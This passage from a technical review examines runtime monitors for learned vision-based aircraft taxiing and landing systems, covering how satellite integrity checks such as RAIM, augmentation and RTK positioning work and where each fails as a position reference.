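The reset is the weak point of the design. The satellite monitor drifts without it, but the reset sets the monitor's starting position from a camera image.

Suppose an aircraft is 6 metres right of the centreline on a 45-metre-wide runway, and the satellite monitor reports this correctly. A painted marking runs parallel to the centreline, 8 metres to its right. The edge detector mistakes this marking for the centreline and reports that the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline. If a reset happens then, the satellite monitor's estimate jumps from 6 metres right to 2 metres left. The monitor still measures every later movement correctly, but its estimate of the aircraft's position is 8 metres too far left.

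| True position | Satellite monitor without the reset | Satellite monitor after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m right | 6 m right | 2 m left |
| 15 m right | 15 m right | 7 m right |
| 23 m right | 23 m right | 15 m right |

In the earlier worked example, the boundary test had to act when the aircraft was 15 metres from the centreline. After the bad reset, the monitor reads 15 metres only when the aircraft's centre is 23 metres from it, half a metre beyond the runway's edge.

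The network might well make the same mistake at the same time. In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline in the morning. At night, from the same starting point, the marking was too dim to mislead it, and the aircraft taxied successfully. An edge detector is also designed to pick out brightly lit stripes. One marking could therefore mislead the network and corrupt the satellite monitor, as well as the inertial monitor if it started from either estimate, and all their estimates would then agree.

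Resetting less often makes the satellite monitor more independent, but it leaves more time for drift. A sensible precaution is to accept a reset only if the correction is no larger than the drift that could have built up since the last one. With a drift of 3 centimetres per second, a monitor that was reset a minute ago should be at most 1.8 metres out, so it would reject the 8-metre jump. After five minutes, the possible drift is 9 metres, so it would accept the same jump. Cofer did not describe such a check.

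Another option is to reset from the receiver's latitude and longitude and a surveyed centreline. That position may be off by a few metres, but paint and shadows don't affect it.

### A learned monitor with a satellite fallback

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal took the opposite approach on the same task, using a learned detector to determine when to switch. They published it first in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), then in the longer 2024 paper that supplied several of the examples above. They ran all their experiments in the X-Plane flight simulator.

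Gupta and colleagues first mapped where TaxiNet fails. The unsafe set contains the starting positions and headings from which the network steers the aircraft off the runway within a fixed time. To find it, they laid out a grid of about a million combinations of cross-track error, heading and distance along the runway. They rendered the camera image and recorded the resulting steering command at each point, then calculated which points lead off the runway within 8 seconds. The later version extended the period to 10 seconds and used a neural network to approximate the calculation. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate a million separate runs.

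The researchers then used the map to label images from inside the unsafe set as dangerous and the rest as safe, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They tested it on times of day and on two airports that were not in the training data.

| Version of the classifier | Dangerous images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, range across five airports | 90–97% | 90–98% |
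| 2024, ordinary threshold | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| 2024, threshold set to catch 99.5% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| 2024, threshold reset using images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The third row shows the limits of a statistical guarantee. The researchers chose the threshold so that the classifier would catch 99.5% of dangerous images, but that guarantee holds only for images drawn from the same mix of conditions as the calibration images. On new runways in the evening, the classifier caught slightly less than 99.5%. The extra caution also caused many false alarms in some places. At San Francisco, the classifier caught 99.9% of dangerous images but classified only 70 to 72% of all images correctly, so more than a quarter of the images there set off false alarms.

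The classifier's misses clustered near the border of the unsafe set, where safe and dangerous images can look almost identical. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which caused errors in TaxiNet. No training runway had such lines, so the classifier had not learned that they were a problem. Satellite positioning doesn't depend on runway markings, so it doesn't have this weakness.

With the fallback that slows the aircraft, the unsafe set shrank from 25.75% of the starting conditions to 18.24% in the 2023 version (a 29% reduction) and 14.83% in the 2024 version (a 42% reduction). Retraining TaxiNet on its own failures, without a monitor, shrank the set by 20%.

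These percentages are not failure rates, because they count starting conditions on a map, including many that a normal taxi run would never reach. Both papers give 25.75% as the figure without a monitor, but the second describes sampling positions up to 15 metres from the centreline, and 10 metres counts as off the runway. A third of that range is unsafe from the start, which is already more than 25.75%, so the figure probably belongs to the narrower range in the first paper.

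Slowing down can also postpone a failure without preventing it. If the classifier flags every image, the aircraft slows from 5 to 2.5 metres per second in ten seconds and is still moving when the calculation stops. Some starting points may have dropped out of the unsafe set only because the aircraft now needs eleven or twelve seconds to reach the edge.

For the satellite fallback the researchers published a plot and no number. The plot shows a much smaller unsafe set, but the simulated satellite errors were very kind. The fallback put them into TaxiNet's own steering rule:

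turn rate = tan(−0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error)

If the 1-metre random noise is redrawn 25 times a second, its average over one second is only about 0.2 metres out, and the aircraft's motion smooths out the noise in this way. Real satellite errors can last for minutes, too long to average out like this. Under this rule, the aircraft settles where the reported cross-track error is zero, so a steady 3-metre error would make it taxi 3 metres to one side of the centreline. The treatment of heading was also optimistic, because a single-antenna receiver measures the direction of travel, not where the nose points, and it measures neither when the aircraft is standing still.

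The monitoring added about 10 milliseconds per image, during which the aircraft moves 5 centimetres. With the classifier and the fallback, the system handled 25 images a second, compared with 33 for TaxiNet alone. A position monitor would need even less computing. He and Schumann describe the computing needs of their rule-based monitor as minimal compared with the network's.

### False alarms and missed faults

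Only one of these projects measured false alarms and missed faults over whole runs. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the researchers trained a taxiing network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in rain, snow and other conditions in X-Plane. They counted an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees as a fault. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

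The trigger was a second network trained to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is also unfamiliar to the taxiing network. The researchers used 100 runs to set the threshold for a poor reconstruction and tested it on 900 more. When they accepted a 5% chance of missing a fault, false alarms were close to zero. When they accepted 10%, no aircraft exceeded the limit of 6 metres from the centreline, and over 80% of the aircraft that the system stopped would otherwise have failed.

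Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though false alarms were rare. A stop counted as a false alarm only if the network had made no large error. In most of the unnecessary stops, the network probably had made a large error, but the aircraft would have stayed within its limits anyway.

The calibration method comes with a guarantee, and the guarantee shows how far such tests are from aviation's usual standards:

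chance of missing a fault ≤ chosen tolerance + 1 ÷ (number of calibration runs with a fault + 1)

With 100 calibration runs, the last term alone is at least 1%. Satellite-guided landing has to keep undetected errors to 2 in 10 million. To bring the term that low, a developer would need about 5 million runs in which the network failed. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of weather is the same in service as in calibration.

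The system used no position reference while it ran. The fallback needed only the aircraft's speed, which the researchers assumed to be exact. Calibration, however, required the aircraft's true position in every run. A simulator provides this, but on a real runway it would have to come from an accurate reference, so a good reference is useful even for a monitor that never uses one in service.

NASA's centreline-tracking monitor has a different problem. Researchers He and Schumann wrote 28 rules and had conventional software check them once a second. One rule flags an aircraft that is already well to the right and has pointed further right for more than 10 seconds. The network being monitored supplies both the position and the heading used in that rule. If the network wrongly puts the aircraft on the centreline, the rule won't flag the error, even if the aircraft runs onto the grass.

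Other rules can catch some such errors indirectly. The network's output must not freeze or jump about, and the system may run only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, which avoids the afternoon shadow. He and Schumann also added a navigation source such as GPS, though they did not treat its measurements as verified. They use it to compare positions only at the start of the run, when the network's estimate must be close to the aircraft's known starting point.

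They also let short violations pass to avoid too many false alarms, but don't report how many false alarms this avoids or how many real faults it hides. The ten-second allowance is long for a taxiing aircraft, which moves 8.7 metres sideways in that time if it travels at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off the line.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Boeing (2025) has since tested machine-learned taxiing on a real aircraft, with pilots as the safeguard. The tests took place at a NASA site in California and used a Cessna Caravan, the type that Chakraborty and colleagues had simulated. Engineers in a trailer typed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft. The crew accepted them and then either taxied by hand or let the system steer.

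Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests were part of a project with EASA on how to regulate safety-related AI. In its announcement of the project, Boeing describes a learned perception system that passes the objects and markings it detects to a control system, which operates the steering, thrust and brakes under pilot oversight. These accounts don't describe an independent position monitor or give tracking errors. Such a monitor was not essential to the tests because two pilots were on board, but it would matter a great deal if the pilots stopped watching.

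Airbus is also testing taxiing software. Pierre Bizet, a flight operations engineer at its research subsidiary UpNext, told Aerospace America that an automated system must know positions to the centimetre and "with very high integrity". Collins's satellite monitor was not built to that standard and could be off by metres after a few minutes without a reset.

Research on monitors has mostly been done in simulation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests a safety filter on a simulated taxiing network that sorts images into bands of cross-track and heading error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses taxiing as one of two benchmarks for a learned model of what the camera would see. It applies its full verification procedure only to the other benchmark, emergency braking, which it describes as the one that is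 still an open problem.

Landing research has moved towards checks inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a position estimate when the network has found too few relevant features in the image. Like the runway-corner check described earlier, this needs no position from an outside source, so jamming cannot disable it. However, it cannot detect a wrong estimate when the features all look right.

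### The missing tests: a faulty reference

The researchers broke the network in many ways, with shadows, rain, unfamiliar runways and dirt on the lens. They hardly touched the reference.

| Experiment | Basis for switching | Fallback | Errors in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofer | Non-learned position | Slow or stop | None reported |
| Gupta and colleagues | Learned image classifier | Slow or stop | No reference used |
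| Chakraborty and colleagues | Learned image classifier | Steer by satellite, or slow or stop | Random noise only |
| *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* | Learned measure of unfamiliar images | Stop | Speed assumed exact |
| He and Schumann | Rules, largely on the network's own output | Another network, or a verified fallback | None reported |

A proper test would add faults to the reference and run each one with both a healthy and a failing network. Runs with the healthy network would show how often a bad reference stops an aircraft that was taxiing correctly. Those with the failing network would show how often a bad reference hides a real departure. Useful faults include a constant offset of several metres, a slow drift, a signal that disappears just as glare hits the camera, and, for the Collins design, a reset onto the wrong stripe.

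Such a test is practical. If 3,000 runs with a given fault produce no missed departure, a developer can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 departures under those conditions. He and Schumann needed about 3 minutes to simulate a run, so the test would take about 150 hours for each type of fault, or less with several simulators in parallel. Making the faults realistic is harder, because it requires receiver recordings made while taxiing past real hangars and terminals.

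## How does a satellite receiver know that its own position is wrong?

A satellite receiver can check whether the signals it receives agree with each other, but it cannot measure its position error. Each satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance, or range. Three ranges would fix the position if the receiver's clock were perfect. But receivers use cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every range by 300 metres. Because the error is the same for all satellites, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown and solve for it with a fourth satellite.

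Any satellite beyond the fourth provides a check on the others. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Space Force, reports an average of 10.4 GPS satellites in view worldwide and about 6 at the worst-placed site. It also calculates that, on average, the satellites' arrangement turns a metre of random error in each range into about 0.8 metres of horizontal error and 1.3 metres of vertical error. Height is harder to measure because all the satellites are above the receiver.

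### Where range errors come from

An error of a billionth of a second in a satellite's clock changes the measured range to it by 30 centimetres. The clock and orbit data that satellites broadcast are predictions, which ground controllers typically update about once a day. Montenbruck and Steigenberger (2025) report in *The 2024 GPS accuracy improvement initiative* that the typical range error from clocks and orbits was about 50 centimetres for more than a decade and has been about 30% lower since early 2024.

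The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, delays satellite signals by an amount that changes with the time of day and solar activity. The error is often several metres and can reach tens of metres. A receiver that uses one frequency has to correct it with a model or outside data. A receiver that uses two frequencies can measure most of the delay, because the ionosphere delays each frequency by a different amount.

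Reflections are a more local problem. If a signal reaches the antenna both directly and off a wall, the two copies overlap and blur the arrival time, usually by the equivalent of a few metres. If a building blocks the direct path, the receiver may track only the reflection, and the measured range is then too long by the extra distance the signal travelled. A wall 20 metres away can add as much as 40 metres. The satellite's operators cannot detect either error because the satellite itself is working correctly.

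### How RAIM tests the ranges

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, tests the redundant ranges against each other. The receiver starts from an approximate position and calculates what each range should be from there. It subtracts these predictions from the measured ranges and divides each difference by its expected error, so that ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. The differences z then follow a linear model:

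z = Hx + v + f

Here x holds the corrections to the position and the clock that the receiver solves for. Each row of H gives the change in one satellite's range for a small change in each of the four unknowns. The noise is v, and the fault is f, which is zero when everything works.

The receiver picks the corrections x̂ that fit the ranges best by the method of least squares, x̂ = H†z, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. The residual r is the part of the measurements that even the best-fitting position leaves unexplained:

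r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH†)(v + f)

The true x has dropped out, so the receiver can calculate r without knowing its true position. If there is no fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-square distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared random errors) with n − 4 degrees of freedom for n satellites. With ten satellites, the squared length averages 6, and noise pushes it above 27.9 in 1 check in 10,000. A designer who accepts that rate of false alarms sets the threshold at 27.9. With four satellites, r is always zero, however wrong the ranges are. The receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and six to work out which satellite to exclude.

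A fault can also shift the position without pushing the residual over the threshold. For each satellite, RAIM therefore calculates a slope:

slope = position error caused by a fault ÷ residual caused by the same fault

A satellite with a steep slope is dangerous because its faults move the position a long way but barely change the residuals. RAIM multiplies the steepest slope, g, by λ, the largest residual a fault could cause while its chance of passing the test still exceeds a tiny permitted limit. Adding an allowance for noise, k × σ, gives the protection level, g × λ + k × σ. Bruvik and colleagues adapted this formula for cameras.

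### The same test with five tape measures

A simpler case shows why extra measurements help. Suppose five tapes measure a distance of exactly 100 metres. Four read 100 and the fifth reads 110. Their average is 102, so the faulty tape causes an error of 2 metres. The residuals, which are the readings minus the average, are −2 metres for each good tape and +8 metres for the bad one. The square root of the sum of their squares is 8.9 metres. The slope is the error divided by this figure, 2 ÷ 8.9, or 0.22.

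With only two tapes, reading 100 and 110, the average is 105 and the residuals are −5 and +5. Their combined length is 7.1 metres, so the slope is 5 ÷ 7.1, or 0.71. In general, an error b in one of n readings shifts the average by b ÷ n and leaves a residual of b × √((n − 1) ÷ n). Dividing one by the other gives

slope = 1 ÷ √(n(n − 1))

The table lists the protection levels calculated from these slopes, assuming that each tape has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The calculations allow one false alarm in 10,000 checks, a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a fault at the limit, and a 1 in 10 million chance that noise exceeds its allowance.

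| Readings | Slope | Fault term | Noise term | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.9 m | 3.8 m | 8.7 m |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.7 m | 2.4 m | 4.1 m |

Going from two readings to five cuts the noise term by about a third and the fault term by about two thirds. Unlike tapes, satellites have unequal slopes. If one satellite is alone in its part of the sky, the others provide little check on its measurement, so its slope is steep. Losing a few satellites behind a hangar can therefore raise the protection level sharply even if six or seven remain.

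### A satellite clock fault in May 2024

On 25 May 2024, the clock on GPS satellite number 48 began to change rapidly at around 15:25. Stein and colleagues report that the range error passed 10.6 metres, the limit for that satellite, at 15:47 and grew to 40 metres, which corresponds to a clock error of about 134 billionths of a second. The satellite broadcast a healthy status until it stopped transmitting at 16:21, 34.5 minutes after the error crossed the limit. The GPS performance standard allows an alert to take up to six hours in the worst case.

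A receiver running RAIM would probably have noticed the full 40 metres, but the earlier stages are harder to detect. Suppose the five tapes each have random errors of 3 metres and one develops a growing fault like the satellite's. When the fault reaches 10 metres, the average is off by 2 metres and the test usually still passes. The fault has to reach about 26 metres before the test catches it 99.9% of the time, and by then the average is off by 5 metres. That error hardly matters to an aircraft high on its approach, but on the ground it is more than three times the deviation that Boeing allowed TaxiNet.

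The error also grew by only about a centimetre per second on average, so a monitor that checks for impossible jumps in position would not have detected it.

### How well RAIM's assumptions hold

RAIM's protection level depends on how often satellites fail. The FAA's *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025) lists seven GPS satellite faults from January 2008 to March 2023, lasting between 7 minutes and 3 hours. In the most extreme case, ground controllers uploaded orbit data that put a satellite 1,700 metres to one side of its true path. With about 30 satellites in service, seven faults come to fewer than 2 per million satellite-hours, compared with 10 per million in the GPS performance commitment.

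The record is worse for the newer civil signals. In 2024, Stein and colleagues counted one fault on the basic civil signal but four on its combination with a second frequency, a rate of 19 per million hours, which broke the commitment. Three of those four were errors of only about 4 to 7 metres, and they counted as faults because the satellites' stated accuracy was better than that. A 7-metre range error would still matter for a taxiing aircraft.

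Basic RAIM also assumes that only one satellite fails at a time, which is reasonable if faults are independent. If each satellite is faulty for 1 hour in 100,000, the chance that two out of ten are faulty at the same moment is about 1 in 200 million.

Faults with a shared cause are harder to rule out. The FAA uses a probability of 1 in 100 million for such faults in GPS but 1 in 5,000 in Galileo, the European constellation. A receiver that relies on Galileo therefore has to allow for the whole constellation being wrong at once, which is one reason newer versions of RAIM compare constellations.

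GPS had a shared fault too in January 2016, when several satellites spent hours broadcasting faulty data on the difference between GPS time and civil time (UTC), as Renfro describes. The US Air Force traced this to ground software and put the time error at 13 microseconds, in a statement included in GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet*. Positions were unaffected because receivers don't need civil time to calculate them. A similar software fault in the orbit data could have been far more serious.

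The third assumption is that everyday errors stay within a known bell curve. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits do so easily. In early 2023, the FAA found that a curve 57% as wide as the promised one would have covered the everyday errors of even the worst GPS satellite. But no comparable record exists for signal reflections beside a particular hangar, and the errors they cause may not follow a bell curve.

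### When most of the signals are wrong

In a city street, buildings block the satellites on both sides and leave mainly those overhead and along the street. The receiver may still track the blocked satellites by their reflected signals. Several ranges are then too long at once, which violates the assumption that only one is faulty, and few satellites with a direct signal remain to check them against.

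Suppose three of the five tape measures read 110 metres and two correctly read 100. The average is 106 metres, and the test may detect that the readings disagree. If the receiver then looks for the readings that fit together best, it will discard the two correct ones. The remaining three agree on 110, so the residual is zero even though the error has grown from 6 metres to 10.

In the worst case, all the readings are wrong in a way that agrees. Someone who transmits false satellite signals can calculate the ranges that a receiver would measure at some other place and broadcast signals to match. In the equations, a shift of the position by d corresponds to the fault f = Hd, and because HH†H = H, the residual is

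r = (I − HH†)(v + Hd) = (I − HH†)v

The fault no longer shows in r, but the position is wrong by d. Bruvik and colleagues point out that the protection level would be infinite if RAIM had to allow for faults of this kind. It is finite only because RAIM assumes that faults are confined to particular sets of satellites. Using more satellites does not help if the false transmitter imitates all of them, so the receiver needs other evidence, such as motion sensor data or the direction the signals come from.

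### What augmentation adds

Augmentation systems check the satellites from the ground. Dautermann and Ludwig describe the two main types, both of which use ground stations at surveyed positions. Because each station's position is known, the station can measure the error in its range to each satellite. The system then sends corrections, error bounds and warnings to aircraft.

Satellite-based augmentation covers a continent. A network of ground stations collects the data, and geostationary satellites relay it to aircraft. Europe's system is called EGNOS and the American one WAAS. Ground-based augmentation serves one airport, using several receivers on the airfield and a local radio link. It corrects errors more precisely because the aircraft is close to the receivers, so the satellite signals reach both through nearly the same part of the atmosphere.

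EGNOS improves integrity mainly by warning users faster. GPS took more than half an hour to withdraw the faulty satellite in 2024, while EGNOS must warn users within 6 seconds. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, the system has up to 5.2 of those seconds and the equipment on board has the other 0.8. Some users want future services to cut the total to between 1.5 and 5 seconds.

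The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, gives the international requirements for different stages of flight. EUSPA has since issued a newer version with revised coverage maps, according to Inside GNSS's *EGNOS Safety of Life Updates*.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Permitted integrity risk | Time to alert |
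|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise over oceans or remote areas | 7.4 km | none | 1 in 10 million per hour | 5 minutes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 1 in 10 million per hour | 10 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 2 in 10 million per approach | 10 s |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 s |

In a Category I approach, the pilot must normally see the runway by a height of 200 feet, about 60 metres. The looser vertical limits for these approaches apply only if the chance of a vertical error above 10 metres, with everything working normally, is below 1 in 10 million per approach. This condition is needed because the aircraft still has to descend the last 60 metres safely after the pilot takes over visually.

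Category III covers landings in very poor visibility, including automatic ones. The Philippine aviation authority's rules (CAAP, 2023) add requirements for ground-based augmentation in these conditions. A European study, the *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, uses a limit of 1 in a billion landings with erroneous guidance. This is 200 times stricter than the limit for a Category I approach, and satellite-based augmentation does not offer this level of protection.

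Augmentation also has gaps. EUSPA commits to keeping the approach service available 99% of the time over most of Europe's land area, which allows about 14 minutes a day without it. Even in the core of the region, the commitment allows up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the service in any 15 seconds. This is about 12 times the international target, though authorities may still publish approaches if they take precautions. The coverage maps also exclude days with unusually strong geomagnetic storms, when ionospheric errors are hardest to correct.

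Neither type of augmentation can correct a reflection next to the aircraft, because the ground stations do not receive it. The EGNOS figures assume a clear view of the sky down to 5 degrees above the horizon. A hangar that rises 15 metres above the antenna blocks that view from as far as 170 metres away, so the figures will often not apply to an aircraft near a terminal.

### From approach limits to taxiways and lanes

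The smallest horizontal limit in the table is 40 metres, which is 27 times the 1.5 metres that Boeing wanted for taxiing and 70 times the 0.57 metres that Reid and colleagues allow a car on a motorway.

EGNOS's errors are usually far smaller than its limits. EUSPA commits to a horizontal error below 3 metres 95% of the time, but 3 metres is still twice Boeing's figure and five times the car's, and the commitment doesn't cover the remaining 5% of the time.

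The 6-second time to alert is also too long for a car. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 180 metres before the warning arrives. If a wrong position has turned it 1 degree away from the lane, it moves about 3 metres sideways in that time. EUSPA also gives no warranty for uses outside aviation, including cars. In 2023, it noted that only aviation had developed requirements and approval procedures for the service.

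An aviation receiver's warning flag can easily mislead a designer who uses it in a taxiing monitor. The flag depends on the alert limit for the selected phase of flight, so a receiver set for an approach can report a position as usable when it is far too uncertain for taxiing. The monitor should instead read the receiver's protection level and compare it with its own limit. Many receivers for cars and drones do not calculate a protection level and report only an expected accuracy.

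### C2Land, where a camera checked the satellites

The landing system in the German research project C2Land reversed the usual roles by taking its position mainly from satellites and checking it with cameras. According to TU Braunschweig's *Optically aided autonomous landing of eVTOLs and fixed-wing aircraft*, satellite positions are generally accurate enough for a precise landing, but an aircraft cannot verify them without complex ground equipment. Procedures based on satellite augmentation therefore guide aircraft no lower than about 200 feet. Kügler, Mumm and colleagues (2019) note in *Vision-augmented automatic landing of a general aviation fly-by-wire demonstrator* that smaller airfields often lack both instrument landing systems and ground-based augmentation.

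The team modified a Diamond DA42, a small twin-engined aircraft, so that a computer could fly it. AIN's *Automatic Landing Tested in DA42* (2019) dates its first automatic landing to 30 November 2016, using satellite positions with ground-based augmentation and no cameras. The first landing with cameras followed on 21 May 2019 at Wiener Neustadt in Austria, with a safety pilot operating the landing gear, flaps and brakes. Kügler told AIN that the cameras were meant to make certification possible, since the team did not think regulators would approve automatic landing on augmented satellite positions alone.

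One camera worked in visible light and the other in infrared. TU Braunschweig describes image processing that reduces the picture to black and white, extracts the edges and keeps the straight lines. It then picks out the lines that could be the runway's sides, near end and centreline, and uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. At long range, the lines are easier to find reliably than the corners. This method needs no learned model, though the university has since also trained neural networks to find runways.

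TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019) describes how the system could use this independent position to keep checking the satellite position below 200 feet. The landings show that the two sources can work together on a real aircraft. They are weaker evidence that the cameras would detect a bad satellite position, because neither the university's announcement nor AIN's account mentions a satellite fault during the flights. Feeding the system a false satellite position at a safe height would have been a more direct test.

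### Judging a camera near the ground

C2Land needed a camera to confirm the satellite position in the last 200 feet of descent, so the satellite position is a weak basis for overruling a camera there. On a normal 3-degree descent, an aircraft at 200 feet is about 1.2 kilometres from touchdown. At 70 metres per second it covers that distance in 17 seconds, which leaves little time to act on a satellite warning that may take 6 seconds to arrive.

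The satellite position is more useful farther from the runway. Bruvik and colleagues found that a camera's protection level can reach tens of metres at 2 kilometres. An augmented satellite position may well be better at that distance, and the aircraft still has plenty of height to go around. As the aircraft descends, the runway fills more of the image and the camera's position error shrinks, while the satellite error stays about the same. At some point the camera becomes more accurate, provided the runway in the image is the right one.

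Even close to the ground, a satellite position can reveal a gross error by the camera controller. A network that lines up with a parallel taxiway may be 100 metres or more from the runway. With a protection level of 15 metres, the satellite position can reveal that error, but it can't show that the camera is 5 metres off the centreline. If the two positions differ by 5 metres, the monitor should leave the camera controller in control unless other evidence shows that the controller is wrong.

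Even a much larger difference does not prove that the camera is wrong, because reflections or false signals may have shifted the satellite position while leaving its residual small. An aircraft in the air can go around whichever one is wrong, but it should not use the satellite position to steer back to the centreline. For finer checks while taxiing, the monitor needs a reference with errors well below a metre and a way to detect when the reference loses that accuracy.

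## Can centimetre-level RTK positioning be relied on as the reference?

Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning can be accurate enough for a taxiing or lane-keeping monitor, because its errors under open sky are usually a few centimetres at most. But it is hard to tell when that accuracy has been lost. RTK depends on counting radio wavelengths, and a receiver that has miscounted still reports an uncertainty of about a centimetre.

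### Measuring distance in wavelengths

Ordinary satellite positioning times a code carried on the radio signal, which gives each range to within a metre or so. The carrier, the radio wave that carries the code, can be measured much more precisely. On the GPS L1 frequency, one wave is 19 centimetres long, and a receiver can measure its place within a wave to about 2 millimetres. The waves all look the same, though, so the receiver can count those that arrive after it locks on to a signal but not those that already lay between it and the satellite, which number more than 100 million for a satellite overhead.

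RTK first removes the errors that two receivers share. A base station at a surveyed position tracks the same satellites and sends its measurements to the vehicle, often over the mobile network. Subtracting the base's measurements from the vehicle's removes the satellite clock errors and most of the atmospheric delay. Subtracting one satellite's result from each of the others then removes the errors of the two receivers' own clocks. In simplified form, the equations in *SeA-RVINS* (2026), which describes an RTK system for city driving, become:

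code difference = geometry + noise of up to a metre or so

phase difference = geometry + λN + noise of a few millimetres

The geometry term depends on the vehicle's position, λ is the wavelength and N is an unknown whole number. As with augmentation, errors from signal reflections near the vehicle remain.

The receiver next estimates the position and every N together, ignoring the fact that N must be whole. It might get 7.2 for one satellite and 12.9 for another. This is the float solution, and it is only about as good as the code measurements, with errors of decimetres to metres. The receiver then looks for the set of whole numbers n that best matches the float values N̂:

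minimise (N̂ − n)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (N̂ − n)

Q describes how uncertain the float values are and how their errors are linked. An error in the float position shifts all the values together, and rounding each value separately would ignore that link. Once the whole numbers are found, the precise phase equations give the fixed solution. If a bridge or a tree interrupts the signal, the receiver loses count of the carrier cycles and has to find N again.

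### Accepting a fix

The best set of whole numbers may still be wrong, so most receivers apply a ratio test before using it. They divide the misfit of the second-best set by that of the best and accept the fix if the ratio is high enough, usually at least 3. An example with a single unknown, whose true value is 7, shows how the test behaves:

| Float estimate | Best candidate (squared misfit) | Second best (squared misfit) | Ratio | Result |
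|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 7 (0.04) | 8 (0.64) | 16 | Right fix accepted |
| 7.4 | 7 (0.16) | 8 (0.36) | 2.25 | Right fix rejected |
| 8.1 | 8 (0.01) | 9 (0.81) | 81 | Wrong fix accepted |

In the last row, a reflection has shifted the float estimate by 1.1 wavelengths, or 21 centimetres, and the wrong answer passes the ratio test more easily than the right one did. This happens less often in a real receiver, which solves for many whole numbers at once, because a wrong set has to fit the measurements from all the satellites. But the ratio still measures only how much better the best candidate fits than the next one.

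A receiver can also calculate the chance that its whole numbers are right. If σ is the uncertainty of each float value in wavelengths, after a transformation that removes most of the links between them, the chance is the product of one term per value:

chance of a correct fix = product of [2Φ(1 ÷ 2σ) − 1]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Ten values with σ = 0.2 give an 88% chance that all are fixed correctly. *SeA-RVINS* accepts anything above 86% if the resulting position shift also passes checks on its size. That is reasonable for a system meant to give the best position most of the time, but a monitor's reference needs a much lower risk of error. The formula also assumes that the float values are unbiased, and reflections bias them.

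### What one wrong wavelength does

If a car has one satellite overhead and another directly to its right, 30 degrees above the horizon, moving the car 22 centimetres to the left increases the distance to the second satellite by 19 centimetres, or one wavelength, and hardly changes the distance to the first. A receiver that has N wrong by one for this pair can put the car 22 centimetres to one side of its true position. An error of five wavelengths would put it 1.1 metres off. The receiver would still report an uncertainty of about a centimetre, because its calculation assumes that N is right.

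If only one satellite out of ten has the wrong number of wavelengths, the ranges disagree by far more than their few millimetres of noise, and a residual test like the one in RAIM should detect the error. The dangerous errors are sets of wrong numbers that are consistent with the same false position. A second frequency removes many of these, but the ones that remain can be larger. GPS L2 has a wavelength of 24.4 centimetres, so an error in range has to be close to a whole number of both L1 and L2 wavelengths. The shortest length at which the two match to within a centimetre is 1.71 metres, which is nine L1 wavelengths or seven L2 wavelengths.

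A 22-centimetre error is harmless on a runway, where Boeing allowed the aircraft 1.5 metres, but it matters more in a lane. If the camera estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and RTK reports 0.01, the comparison test with k = 5 has a threshold of 0.5 metres. An undetected 22-centimetre error would use up nearly half of that and, with ten independent checks a second, raise false alarms from 0.02 an hour to about 90, even with the camera controller working perfectly.

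### How often accepted fixes are wrong

In road tests, a few per cent of RTK fixes were wrong. *MLISB-RTK* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined about 20,000 positions from 24 vehicle recordings and counted a fix as wrong if it was more than 30 centimetres out. The ratio test accepted 305 wrong fixes, about 2.8% of all those it accepted. It also rejected a quarter of the right ones, and nearly half on the hardest drive. *Improvement of Reliability Determination Performance of Real Time Kinematic Solutions* reports that 2.1% of fixes were at least 30 centimetres out on a 12.5-kilometre urban route with an elevated railway and a pedestrian bridge.

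| Test | Counted as wrong | Share of accepted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, all drives | over 0.3 m | 2.8% |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, hardest drive | over 0.3 m | 3.4% |
| *Improvement of Reliability Determination Performance* | 0.3 m or more | 2.1% |
| *SeA-RVINS*, three versions | 0.5 m or more | 0.7%, 2.5% and 6.0% |

The three versions of SeA-RVINS processed the same drive through Austin, Texas, and differed only in how they reduced the influence of suspect measurements. That choice alone produced a ninefold difference in wrong fixes, so a general figure for RTK is a poor guide to how a particular receiver will perform.

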